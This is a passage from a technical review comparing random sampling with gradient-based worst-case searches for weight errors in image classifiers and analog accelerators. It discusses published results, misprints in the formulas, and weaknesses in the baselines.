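| 32 | 9.8 | 33% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 6% | 8% |
| 60,000 | 424 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 11 million | 5,745 | 0.06% | 0.08% |

More computing power would not change this much. With 60,000 weights, a draw would have to be 42 standard deviations from the mean to reach 10% of the linear worst case, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁹⁰. Randomly moving every weight up or down by exactly ε helps a little because it makes the standard deviation √3 times as large. The most damaging of 100,000 such draws would reach 1.8% of the linear worst case instead of 1.0%.

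Sampling does far better with 32 adjustable quantities, the number in the optical processor that Roy and colleagues simulated. With that many, the best of 1,000 draws in the linear model reaches about a third of the worst case. Results from a system that small are therefore little evidence of how sampling would perform on a network with 60,000 independent weights.

### Where the calculation breaks down

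The figure √(3d) applies when all weights have equal gradients, which is the least favourable case for sampling. If only 600 of the 60,000 weights affected the loss, all equally, the worst case would be 42 standard deviations from the mean, and the best of 100,000 draws would reach about 10% of that distance.

Weights in real networks differ greatly in importance. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) report in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* that in many image models even 100,000 random sign changes do not consistently reduce accuracy, while a few chosen ones can destroy it. This makes sampling look worse because of how many weights each draw changes. A draw that changes only a few weights will usually miss the important ones, while a draw that adds an error to every weight disturbs the important ones too.

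The calculation also assumes independent errors. If a change in temperature moved all the weights in a layer together, there would be closer to one independent error per layer than one per weight, and sampling would cover the possibilities much better. When Roy and colleagues tied the settings of their four layers together, the gap between sampling and search narrowed. Tying the settings also changes which perturbations are allowed, so the narrowing isn't due only to having fewer dimensions.

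The most serious omission is curvature. The next term in the expansion of the loss depends on the second derivatives Hᵢⱼ, and for independent uniform errors it raises the loss on average by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6} \sum_{i} H_{ii}.$$

The linear terms cancel because errors can be positive or negative, but the second-order terms depend on squared errors, which are always positive. If the diagonal second derivatives are mostly positive, which is likely near a minimum of the loss, these terms add up over all the weights. They grow with ε², whereas the linear terms grow with ε, so random errors that are harmless at one ε can cause severe damage at an ε ten times as large.

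Curvature also makes linear estimates of the worst case unreliable. In the optical study, a local linear estimate of the damage ranged from 0.27 to 1.79 times the error that search found. The √(3d) calculation explains why random sampling misses the worst case, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case from a sampled result.

### Random and gradient-chosen errors compared

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, derived a similar result for perturbations of a fixed overall length and tested it by applying 10,000 random perturbations of length 0.0005 to a language model. In 99.5% of cases the loss changed by less than 0.00007. They calculated from the linear formula, but did not measure, that a perturbation of the same length along the gradient would raise the loss by 0.044, about 600 times as much. The linear theory had also predicted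 that 99.5% of the random changes would be below 0.000025. The measured threshold was nearly three times as high, and curvature is a likely reason for the difference.

They then measured accuracy on several tasks. When the limit applies to the change in each weight, their gradient method takes one signed step of size ε. Their random method also moves every weight by ε but chooses the directions at random. ResNet-34, a classifier with about 22 million weights, had an accuracy of 72.5% on ImageNet before perturbation.

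| Change to each weight | Accuracy, random signs | Accuracy, signs from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | within 0.1 points of 72.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | within 0.1 points of 72.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At ε = 0.001, random sampling would have found nothing wrong with the network, even though a single gradient step reduces its accuracy to 22%. At ε = 0.1, both methods reduce accuracy to chance (0.1% for 1,000 classes). A comparison of the two methods therefore depends heavily on ε, and a paper that reports only one large value could easily miss the difference.

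The same results show that the linear model can greatly exaggerate the gap between random and worst-case perturbations. With random signs and equal gradients, it predicts a worst case √d, or about 4,700, standard deviations from the mean. But random changes of 0.01 did nearly as much damage as gradient-chosen changes of 0.001, so a tenfold increase in ε almost made up for having no gradient. This must be partly because a single gradient step doesn't find the worst case, so the true gap at 0.001 could be wider. The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from uneven gradients and curvature.

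On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues computed the gradient on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. This is legitimate when the goal is to find the worst case on a given dataset, but it could overstate the damage on new images. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the choice of images matters little. There they computed the gradient on training images, and changes of 0.001 still reduced test accuracy from 94.3% to 36.1%, while random ones had almost no effect.

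The gap between random and gradient-chosen changes was even wider when fewer weights could change. With a limit of 100 weights and a change of 1 allowed to each (ε = 1), random changes left ResNet-34 at about 72.5% accuracy, while gradient-chosen changes reduced it to 0.1%. The gradient method has two advantages here, because it chooses which weights to change as well as the direction. The gap again depends on ε. With the same limit of 100 weights, gradient-chosen changes still left accuracy at 67.5% when ε was 0.1, and even random changes reduced it to 0.2% when ε was 10.

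A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021), replaced the single step with a version of PGD that takes a step on each batch, usually for one pass through the data. It tested the attack on ResNet-101, a larger classifier with 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When each weight could change by at most 0.00005, one gradient step reduced accuracy to 81.0% and the multi-step search reduced it to 62.6%.

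Uniform random errors of up to 0.005, a hundred times the limit in the search, left the network with 92.4% accuracy, and errors of up to 0.01 left it with 17.1%. Random errors had to be between 100 and 200 times as large to reduce accuracy as much as the multi-step search did. This ratio is more informative than the accuracies at any single ε because it shows roughly how much a random test would overestimate the network's tolerance. The ratio is specific to this network, and a stronger search might raise it.

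### Importance sampling for rare failures

Importance sampling makes it much cheaper to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Instead of drawing perturbations from the assumed distribution, with density ρ, the experimenter draws them from another distribution, with density q, that produces failures more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely it was under the assumed distribution relative to the one used:

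$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\Delta W_j \text{ is bad}\big]\; \frac{\rho(\Delta W_j)}{q(\Delta W_j)}.$$

The indicator equals 1 for a bad perturbation and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every bad perturbation that ρ can.

Suppose a chip fails when one particular combination of its errors, which follows a standard Gaussian, exceeds 5. The probability of this is about 1 in 3.5 million. Plain sampling would need about 350 million draws to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10%. If the experimenter shifts the mean of the Gaussian from 0 to 5, about half of the draws fail, and roughly 570 draws give the same precision.

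The saving depends on knowing where to shift the distribution, and a poor choice can produce an underestimate that looks precise. In the classifier with two weights, the perturbations that cause an error lie in two opposite corners of the allowed square. An experimenter who knew of only one corner and sampled around it would typically estimate the failure probability at 1.6%, when the true value is 3.1%, and could not detect the mistake from the samples.

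Making all the errors larger does not avoid the problem. If 60,000 independent Gaussian errors are each drawn with a standard deviation 10% above the assumed one, the ratio ρ/q typically differs between draws by ten orders of magnitude or more, so a handful of draws determine the estimate. In a large network, importance sampling is practical only if the shift is confined to a few directions that matter, and finding those directions usually takes a gradient or an earlier search. Importance sampling is therefore most useful after a search has found a damaging perturbation, to estimate how likely similar damage is under an assumed distribution.

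Circuit designers also use statistical blockade, which skips full simulation of the draws that a fast classifier predicts to be harmless. They then fit a curve to the worst results and extrapolate to rarer ones. Roy and colleagues tried this extrapolation on the largest 1% of errors from their random draws. On two of their four tasks, the fitted curve's upper limit was below an error that search had found.

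## Weight PGD compared with Monte Carlo sampling on image classifiers

In 2022, Yan and colleagues compared weight PGD, random sampling and their own gradient search on six image classifiers. They later named their search LWC, for Lagrange-based worst-case analysis. They reprinted the results in 2023, and Qin and colleagues summarised the main finding in March 2026, so all three publications rest on the same experiments. Both gradient searches found far more damage than sampling. The evidence that LWC is a better search than weight PGD is weaker, because the description of the PGD baseline omits most of its settings.

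### The six classifiers and the sampling test

The smallest network is LeNet, trained on MNIST. ConvNet, a plain convolutional network for CIFAR-10, has 6.4 million weights according to the *SWIM* paper by Yan and colleagues. Three of the six networks are ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last is VGG-16, an older and larger design, trained on ImageNet. LeNet and ConvNet use 4 bits for each weight and the others use 8. Each simulated memory device holds 2 bits, so a 4-bit weight occupies two devices and an 8-bit weight occupies four.

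The perturbation bound is 0.03 for every network. If this is a fraction of the full range of weights, it is less than half the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values (1/15 of the range) but more than seven times the gap between neighbouring 8-bit values (1/255 of the range).

For the sampling test, Yan and colleagues drew 100,000 random perturbations for each network and kept the lowest accuracy. This was a large sample, since the studies they cite drew at most 10,000. All three methods ran on the same type of graphics processor, so their running times are roughly comparable.

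### How LWC searches for the worst case

LWC tries to minimise the number of correct answers. Because this number has no usable gradient, LWC replaces it with the margin loss, which is the margin cut off at zero once the network misclassifies the image:

$$p(x,t) = \max\Big\{O_t - \max_{i \neq t} O_i,\; 0\Big\}$$

Here Oᵢ is the perturbed network's score for class i, and t is the correct class. For the cat picture with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the loss is 1.0. If a perturbation lowers the cat score to 0.9, the answer changes to dog and the loss drops to zero. Making the network more wrong about that picture doesn't reduce the loss further, so only images the network still classifies correctly contribute to the total.

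The formula printed in 2022 swaps the two scores. For the cat picture, the printed loss is zero while the network is right and 0.1 once it is wrong, so minimising it would favour the correct answer. In 2023, Yan and colleagues corrected the signs in their list of possible losses but not in the formula for the one they chose. The reversed formula is almost certainly a misprint, because a search that minimised it could not have produced their results.

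LWC adds up the margin loss over the whole dataset. If some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify every image, the total is zero there, and minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising accuracy. Otherwise, the perturbation with the lowest loss may not be the one with the lowest accuracy. Suppose one perturbation leaves two images with margins of 1 each, and another leaves them with margins of 0 and 3. The first has the lower total (2 instead of 3), but the network still classifies both images correctly, whereas it misclassifies one under the second.

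Weight PGD enforces the bound by clipping. LWC instead adds the size of the perturbation to the quantity that it minimises:

$$c \sum_{(x,t) \in D} p(x,t) \;+\; \big(\max|\Delta W| - \varepsilon\big)$$

The multiplier c sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and causing more damage. For a given c, LWC minimises this expression with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. It then compares the largest weight change with the bound.

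Yan and colleagues found that on LeNet, a larger c produces more errors and a larger perturbation. They therefore choose c by binary search, increasing it if every weight has changed by at most 0.03 and decreasing it otherwise. The reported worst-case accuracy comes from the largest c that keeps the perturbation within this bound. Each trial value of c requires a new run of Adam.

The published settings list learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and between 10 and 500 iterations. An iteration is presumably a pass through the dataset with many Adam steps. It cannot be a single step, because one step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. For LeNet, 500 steps of 0.00001 would add up to only 0.005, well short of the bound.

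The value of c listed in the settings for LeNet, 10⁻³, is also puzzling because it is ten thousand times the largest value in the plot of how c affects the same network. Averaging the loss over MNIST's 10,000 test images instead of summing it would explain the difference, but this is a guess. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to search for c again.

### The results

Accuracies in the table are percentages and times are in minutes.

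| Network and dataset | Accuracy before perturbation | Lowest found by Monte Carlo | Lowest found by weight PGD | Lowest found by LWC | Monte Carlo time | Weight PGD time | LWC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12 | 97.34 | 13.44 | 7.35 | 900 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 60.12 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 2,700 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 88.77 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5,400 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
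| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 14,400 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 43.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 231,000 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 313,800 | 2,530 | 3,820 |

Monte Carlo sampling took almost four days to test 100,000 random perturbations of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the worst one left the network with 88.77% accuracy. Weight PGD reduced accuracy to 10.00% in 13.3 minutes, and LWC reduced it to 0.00% in 20 minutes. On ImageNet, sampling took 160 days of processor time for ResNet-18 and 218 days for VGG-16.

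Giving each method the same time would have widened the gap. A draw on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 took about 3.2 seconds, so only about 370 draws would have fit in the 20 minutes LWC needed.

Monte Carlo sampling lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on LeNet but by 40 points on Tiny ImageNet. An engineer who saw only these results would probably trust LeNet and worry about the Tiny ImageNet network, although a gradient search severely lowers the accuracy of both.

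Weight PGD reduced five of the six networks to exactly chance accuracy, which is also the accuracy of a network that gives every image the same answer. LWC reduced accuracy further on all six. It brought ResNet-18 to 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Each test set has 10,000 images, so 0.00% means the network got every image wrong, and LWC found the true worst case under this bound. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, an accuracy that rounds to 0.00% could still include one or two correct answers.

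LWC's advantage is least certain on LeNet, where it reached 7.35% and weight PGD reached 13.44%. Elsewhere in the 2022 paper, Yan and colleagues report the 7.35% as an average over three trained networks, with a standard deviation of 3.70 points. They give no standard deviation for weight PGD, so much of the 6-point difference could come from which networks each method attacked. The ConvNet result varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points.

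Yan and colleagues also conclude that deeper networks are more vulnerable, because LWC left ResNet-18 less accurate than ConvNet on CIFAR-10 and less accurate than VGG-16 on ImageNet. This is weak evidence, because the ImageNet difference is about 30 images out of 50,000, and the faster search that Yan and colleagues added in 2023 reversed the order on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 1.51% for ConvNet and 2.03% for ResNet-18. The table does not support their claim that storing weights in fewer bits does not improve the worst case, since every network in it uses 4 or 8 bits and none uses full precision.

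They advise testing every programmed chip in safety-critical uses instead of a random sample. The results show that disastrous chips are possible within the tolerance but suggest that they are very rare. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 100,000 draws give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.003% of chips would score below 88.77%, if real errors follow the sampled distribution. Qin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 summary that such extreme cases "may be exceedingly rare".

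### Inside the worst LeNet

Yan and colleagues examined the LeNet that LWC had damaged most. This network classified most digits as a 1, except for the actual 1s. The shares below are rounded to the nearest 10%.

| True digit | Share classified as 1 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 6 | 100% | none |
| 4 | 90% | 10% as 7 |
| 5, 9 | 90% | 10% as 3 |
| 8 | 80% | 20% as 3 |
| 7 | 60% | 40% as 3 |
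| 1 | 40% | 50% as 2, 10% as 3 |

A network that classified every image as a 1 would score 11.35% on the MNIST test set, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are 1s. A perturbation has to make the network misclassify some of the 1s as well to push accuracy below that. LWC's perturbation made the network misclassify about 60% of the 1s, and the 1s it still classified correctly account for most of the remaining accuracy.

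The damaged network's average confidence, measured as the softmax probability of the chosen class, was 0.90 when it was wrong and 0.47 when it was right. The undamaged LeNet's confidence is close to 1 throughout. A safety system that rejected low-confidence answers would therefore have let most of the damaged network's errors through and rejected many of its few correct answers. The margin loss does not reward confidence once an image is misclassified, so the search was not optimizing for confident errors.

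Yan and colleagues reported in 2023 that 65% of weights had either not changed or changed by the full 0.03. LWC's penalty probably explains the cluster at 0.03. It depends only on the largest change, so once one weight has moved by 0.03, every other weight can move as far without increasing the penalty. The unchanged weights may be ones with no effect on the loss, such as those that feed a unit whose output is always zero.

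Changes were most common in the convolutional layers and the last layer, and Yan and colleagues suggest that these layers have more influence on accuracy. This fits the network's design, since it reuses each convolutional weight at many positions in the image, and the last layer produces the scores directly. But these observations come from one search on one small network, and may not hold for the larger classifiers, which got every image or nearly every image wrong.

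### Gaps in the PGD baseline

The baseline was a modified weight PGD that searches for the smallest successful perturbation instead of using a fixed ε. The 2022 paper wrongly attributes this search to the original attack by Tsai and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues did not attribute it to their own version until 2023.

The difference could affect the results. A search for the smallest successful perturbation need not continue once it succeeds, and neither publication defines success for a whole dataset. If success meant reducing the network to guessing, the attack would have stopped at chance accuracy by design. It might also have used less than the full 0.03, but neither publication reports the size of the perturbations it found.

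Yan and colleagues list LWC's multiplier, learning rate and number of iterations for each network. For weight PGD, they do not give the step size, number of steps, number of restarts or loss function, or say which images they used to compute the gradient. They also chose LWC's loss after trying seven candidates, but they do not mention any similar tuning for weight PGD.

The running times give a rough estimate of how many steps the attack took. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the attack ran for 13.3 minutes, about as long as 250 random draws. A draw needs one forward pass over the test set, and a gradient step takes about as long as three forward passes, so the attack had time for about 80 steps on the full test set. The same calculation gives about 50 steps for ConvNet and nearly 290 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. If the attack ran several times at different perturbation sizes, each run had fewer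 steps. By comparison, Tsai and colleagues used 200 steps on a network with about 111,000 weights.

It is unclear whether LWC's times include every trial value of c or only the final run. If a binary search took ten trials and the table includes only one, LWC would have taken 200 minutes on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. That would still be 27 times faster than sampling, but 15 times slower than weight PGD.

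### The sampled distribution and the bound of 0.03

The distribution behind the 100,000 draws is also unclear. Yan and colleagues refer readers to their model of device errors, but that model gives only the limits on each error, not probabilities. In related work they usually draw errors from a Gaussian. If they used one here with a standard deviation of 0.03, about a third of all weight errors would exceed the bound, and sampling could have used larger errors than the gradient searches. If they drew errors uniformly between −0.03 and 0.03, every draw would stay within the bound.

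The bound of 0.03 also does not follow from the device tolerance of 0.06. That tolerance gives a bound of 0.02 of the full range if it is measured in device levels, and 0.06 if it is a fraction of each device's range. The published conference version by Yan and colleagues has the same wording as the preprint.

The maximum of 0.03 more likely comes from the standard deviation of 0.03 that Yan and colleagues report in *SWIM*, so the size of a typical error seems to have later become the maximum. The reported figure fits their simulation, because a Gaussian with their starting standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at ±0.06, has a standard deviation of 0.034. *U-SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2024) repeats the 0.06 and the 0.03 for 2-bit devices, although *SWIM* assumed 4-bit devices and the combination formula would give different bounds for the two.

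For most of the networks, the choice between bounds of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 makes little difference, because only LeNet comes close to keeping its accuracy at any of them. Yan and colleagues also ran LWC at smaller bounds to find the largest one that lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. That bound was 0.009 for LeNet, 0.003 for ConvNet and 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was below 20% even at 0.001.

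Yan and colleagues do not specify whether their bound of 0.03 refers to the raw weights or to a fraction of each layer's range. Zhang and colleagues found that uniform errors of up to 0.01 in the raw weights reduced ResNet-101's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17.1%. Yan and colleagues' bound was three times as large, yet ResNet-18 still had 88.77% accuracy in the worst of 100,000 random draws. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that 0.03 is a fraction of the range, or that the random errors were much smaller than the bound. Either way, it would be unwise to compare these accuracies with those in other papers at the same nominal ε.

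### How far the comparison can be trusted

Gradient search still outperforms sampling despite all of these gaps. Weight PGD found far more damage than 100,000 draws did on every network, and poor tuning would make it look weaker than it is. Weight PGD was also about 120 to 640 times faster than sampling, and LWC was 80 to 450 times faster on the reported figures. These differences are too large for the uncertainties to account for. Sun and colleagues had already seen the same pattern on other networks, using a single gradient step.

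The size of weight PGD's advantage is less certain. Sampling might have done better if every draw had moved each weight up or down at random by exactly 0.03, but Yan and colleagues do not report trying this.

LWC ranks above weight PGD in the table, but these results do not show how Tsai and colleagues' attack would have performed with the full bound, several random starts and a tuned step size. With those settings, it might also have stopped at chance accuracy. Finding out would require a new run with documented settings, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to include one.

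Recent work on hardware errors has mostly continued to use random noise. *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025) presents a training method called Oriented Variational Forward and tests it under Gaussian device errors. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* tests ResNet-18 under random errors with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.07. Qin and colleagues restate the worst-case result without new experiments and do not mention weight PGD. Roy and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 comparison as the closest precedent for their own, but they search over 32 optical settings rather than individual weights.

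## Why weight PGD underestimates the damage

The most likely cause is the loss function, cross-entropy. In the 2022 comparison, weight PGD left five of the six networks at exactly chance accuracy, while LWC, which uses a margin loss, pushed all six lower. An attack can raise cross-entropy a lot by making a network give every image the same answer, but that network still gets one class right. Rounding and the attack's starting point, step size and choice of images can also hide damage. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that separates these causes, so the role of cross-entropy is inferred from published scores.

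### Scores that match a single answer

Weight PGD's results fit a network that always gives the same answer better than they fit random guessing, which is what Yan and colleagues compare them to. CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet each have the same number of test images in every class, so a network that always gives one answer scores exactly 10.00%, 0.50% or 0.10%, the same scores weight PGD reached. A network that guessed at random would get exactly 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images right only 1.3% of the time, and its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The probability that random guessing would produce all five of weight PGD's scores to two decimal places is less than one in a million.

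Yan and colleagues did not publish the attacked networks' predictions, so this is still an inference. The MNIST results of Tsai and colleagues are better evidence, because they state that their loss was cross-entropy and because the ten digits are not equally common in MNIST. Under attack, their ordinary network scored 9.74% at ε = 0.008 and 0.01, and 8.92% at 0.02 and 0.015 (printed as 0.15, presumably in error). The 10,000 test images include 974 eights and 892 fives, so the network seems to have classified every image as an 8 at the two smaller bounds and as a 5 at the two larger ones. Coincidence is unlikely, since only ten of the 244 possible scores from 8.92% to 11.35% match a digit's share of the test images.

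A perturbation can also make a network predict the same digit for every image by making every unit in a hidden layer output zero. A network without bias terms then gives all ten digits a score of zero, and most software breaks the tie by choosing the first class. Here that would be the digit 0, which would give an accuracy of 9.80%. The observed scores don't match this, so the attack probably raised the score of one digit above the others.

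On CIFAR-10, Tsai and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network whose accuracy was 58.73% before the attack. Accuracy fell to 13.08% at ε = 0.001 and 10.01% at ε = 0.0017, then stayed at 10% for four larger bounds up to 0.0025, so the attack found nothing worse as the allowed set grew.

One of Yan and colleagues' results does not fit this pattern. Weight PGD left LeNet with 13.44% accuracy, which is more than the share of any digit, so the network must have given at least two different answers.

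### Why cross-entropy leads to a single answer

The last layer of a classifier offers an easy way to force one answer. The score of class k is a weighted sum of the outputs z of the layer before, and a ReLU makes those outputs zero or positive. Suppose an attack raises every weight that feeds class k by ε and lowers every weight that feeds the other classes by ε. For any other class i, the gap between the scores becomes

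$$O_k - O_i + 2\varepsilon \sum_j z_j .$$

If the outputs z add up to 100 and ε is 0.03, class k gains 6 points relative to every other class. Tsai and colleagues prove that no change to the last layer within ε can shift the gap between two classes by more than this. The same perturbation has this effect on every image at once, so the attack involves little trade-off between images.

The images that belong to class k become harder to misclassify, but this barely reduces the total loss that the attack is trying to increase. If the network was 99% confident about such an image, its cross-entropy was already only 0.01 and cannot fall below zero, while the loss on all the other images can grow without limit.

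Weight PGD can miss the worst perturbation, as in this example with three equally common classes. Perturbation A makes the network always choose the first class, with a score 9 points above the other two. Perturbation B makes the network misclassify every example, scoring one wrong class 2 points above the true class and the other wrong class equal to the true class.

| Perturbation | Cross-entropy when the true class is the first | Cross-entropy when it is another class | Mean cross-entropy | Mean margin loss | Accuracy |
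|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always the first class | 0.0002 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 33% |
| B, always wrong | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0% |

B does more damage than A, but an attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose A. It would choose B if it minimised the margin loss instead. A single answer has a higher cross-entropy than B whenever it leads the other classes by more than about 3.25 points.

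Cross-entropy does not always favour perturbations that make the network give a single answer. If the allowed set also included a perturbation that made every example wrong by 9 points, its mean cross-entropy would be 9.0 and the attack should choose it over A. Weight PGD underestimates the damage when the allowed perturbations can make the network give the same answer to every example by a wide margin, but can make it wrong on every example only by a narrow one. This seems likely to be common, because a network must tell the classes apart to get every example wrong.

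The gradient further hinders an attack that has already reached A. The gradient with respect to the scores has a size of about 1 for an example that the network misclassifies by 9 points, but only about 0.00025, or 4,000 times less, for one that it classifies correctly by 9 points. Only the correctly classified examples could still lower accuracy, but they will rarely change the direction in which any weight moves, because weight PGD uses just the sign of the summed gradient. With the margin loss, the sizes are 0 for misclassified examples and 1 for correctly classified ones.

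Attacks on inputs largely avoid this problem because each image has its own perturbation, so increasing the loss on an already misclassified image doesn't weaken the attack on the others. Cross-entropy can therefore work well for inputs but badly for weights, where all images share one perturbation. Tsai and colleagues kept this loss when they adapted the attack from inputs to weights.

Cross-entropy is also known to weaken attacks on inputs, because its gradient almost disappears when a network is very confident. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020, deals with this by running one version of PGD with cross-entropy and another with a rescaled margin. The second loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

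Other early attacks on weights used losses with a similar limitation. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) searched for the most damaging bits to flip in a network's stored weights. One version of their attack maximises cross-entropy, and another pushes every image towards the same chosen label. If the second version succeeds completely, the network still classifies images of the chosen class correctly, so its accuracy on balanced data cannot fall below chance. In *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021) attacked the weights during training with a loss that ignores the labels and compares the perturbed network's outputs with those of the unperturbed one. That is reasonable for training a stable network, but the attack can keep increasing this loss by moving the outputs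 further apart on images that the network already gets wrong.

### Evidence from F-LWC

F-LWC, the faster search that Yan and colleagues added in 2023, is the closest to a test of this explanation. It starts at the trained weights and takes signed steps of a fixed size, as weight PGD does, but it uses a margin loss, which Tsai and colleagues' attack does not. Accuracies are percentages and times are in minutes.

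| Network and dataset | Accuracy under weight PGD | Accuracy under F-LWC | Weight PGD time | F-LWC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 13.44 | 11.31 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.00 | 1.51 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.00 | 2.03 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.00 | 40.0 | 28.7 |

F-LWC pushed accuracy well below chance on three of the four networks, and took less time than weight PGD. Therefore, neither the use of signed steps from the trained weights nor a shortage of computing time is enough to explain why weight PGD stopped at chance. The most obvious remaining difference between the two attacks is the loss.

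LeNet is the exception, because F-LWC's 11.31% is only four images below the 11.35% that a network scores by labeling every digit a 1. The margin loss may have led to a single answer there too and then got stuck. However, the 11.31% could be an average over three trained networks, in which case the match may be a coincidence.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Yan and colleagues did not say which loss function their modified weight PGD baseline used, so it may not have been cross-entropy. The published description of F-LWC also has two errors or ambiguities that anyone reproducing it would need to resolve.

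The less serious one is a misprint that swaps the two scores in the margin formula. The F-LWC listing uses this formula as its loss, so following the listing literally would correct the network's mistakes.

The other problem, which could affect the results, is that the listing updates the weights after every mini-batch (a small group of training images) and never clips them to the allowed set. It makes ε/η passes through the training data, where η is the step size, which would keep every weight within ε if it updated them only once per pass. Judging by the reported times, F-LWC made about 12 passes on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, which implies a step size of about 0.0025. If each mini-batch held 128 images, a common choice, those passes would include nearly 4,700 updates. A weight whose gradient kept the same sign would move by almost 12, about 390 times ε. Even a weight that moved up or down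 at random would typically end up about 0.17 from its trained value, almost six times ε.

According to the accompanying text, the perturbation stays strictly within the bound. The program may add up the gradient over a whole pass and then take a single step, with the update misplaced in the listing. This would fit both the text and the running times, but it is a guess. If the listing is accurate, F-LWC searched a larger set than weight PGD did, and its 1.51% on ConvNet is not a valid upper limit on worst-case accuracy at 0.03. Publishing the largest weight change would show whether F-LWC stayed within the bound.

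### An experiment that changes only the loss

A direct test would be to run the same attack twice on one network, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss. Both runs would use the same ε, clipping, starting points, step sizes, images and number of steps. The experimenter would record the accuracy after every step, the largest weight change and the share of images that the network assigns to each class.

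If cross-entropy is the cause, the cross-entropy runs should end with nearly all images in one class, and the margin-loss runs should reach lower accuracy. If runs with both losses stop at chance, the cause must be something else. A margin-loss run could also start from the final weights of a cross-entropy run. If accuracy then quickly fell below chance, that would show that damaging perturbations were easy to reach and that cross-entropy was leading the attack away from them.

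This would not take much compute. At the speeds Yan and colleagues report, one step for ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 test set takes about 10 seconds. Ten starts of 200 steps with each loss would take about 11 hours, compared with 90 hours for their 100,000 random draws.

### A single starting point

Weight PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum with a better loss. In the linear classifier with two weights, the attack failed because it started exactly between two damaging corners. With small steps, it would reach one of those corners from a little over a third of uniformly random starting points in that square, so at least one of ten random starts would succeed about 99% of the time.

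If each start succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of R starts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^R. With q = 0.2, ten starts give an 89% chance. The experimenter can keep the lowest accuracy across all runs.

The unperturbed setting can also be a poor place to start. In the optical processor that Roy and colleagues simulated, eight of the 32 settings are small shifts in alignment, and the gradient with respect to these shifts is zero at the centre of the tolerance range. A search from the exact centre would begin with no information about them, so they moved the starting point slightly at random and also used several starts. The bit-flip attack by Stutz and colleagues likewise begins by flipping a random number of bits.

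Tsai and colleagues ran weight PGD from only one starting point, so their results cannot show whether it reaches similar losses from different starting points, as PGD on images does. Even if every start led to the same accuracy, that would be weak evidence of reliability if the accuracy were at chance. For example, if ten cross-entropy runs on CIFAR-10 each made the network predict a different class for every image, all ten would score 10.00%.

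### Step size and number of steps

F-LWC provides some direct evidence about step size. On ConvNet, Yan and colleagues found that larger steps made the search faster but left the network with higher accuracy, so their shortest runs would have made it look more robust than their longest ones did. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that many small steps did more damage to ResNet-101 than a single step did.

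A fixed step size can also make the attack repeat the same steps. Suppose the loss is highest when a weight has changed by 0.013, and the step size is 0.01. The change goes to 0.01, then alternates between 0.02 and 0.01 without getting any closer to 0.013. If the attack uses the same images at every step, each step depends only on the current weights, so once all the weights return to an earlier position, the attack repeats the steps it took from there.

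*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) exploits this kind of behaviour to end attacks on images early without weakening them. It also notes that a strong attack may need to allow thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately. Tsai and colleagues used 200 steps on weights, and the modified baseline had time for only about 80 on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Results on images don't transfer directly to weights, but 80 steps without a convergence check is hard to defend. A thousand steps on the full test set would have taken less than three hours.

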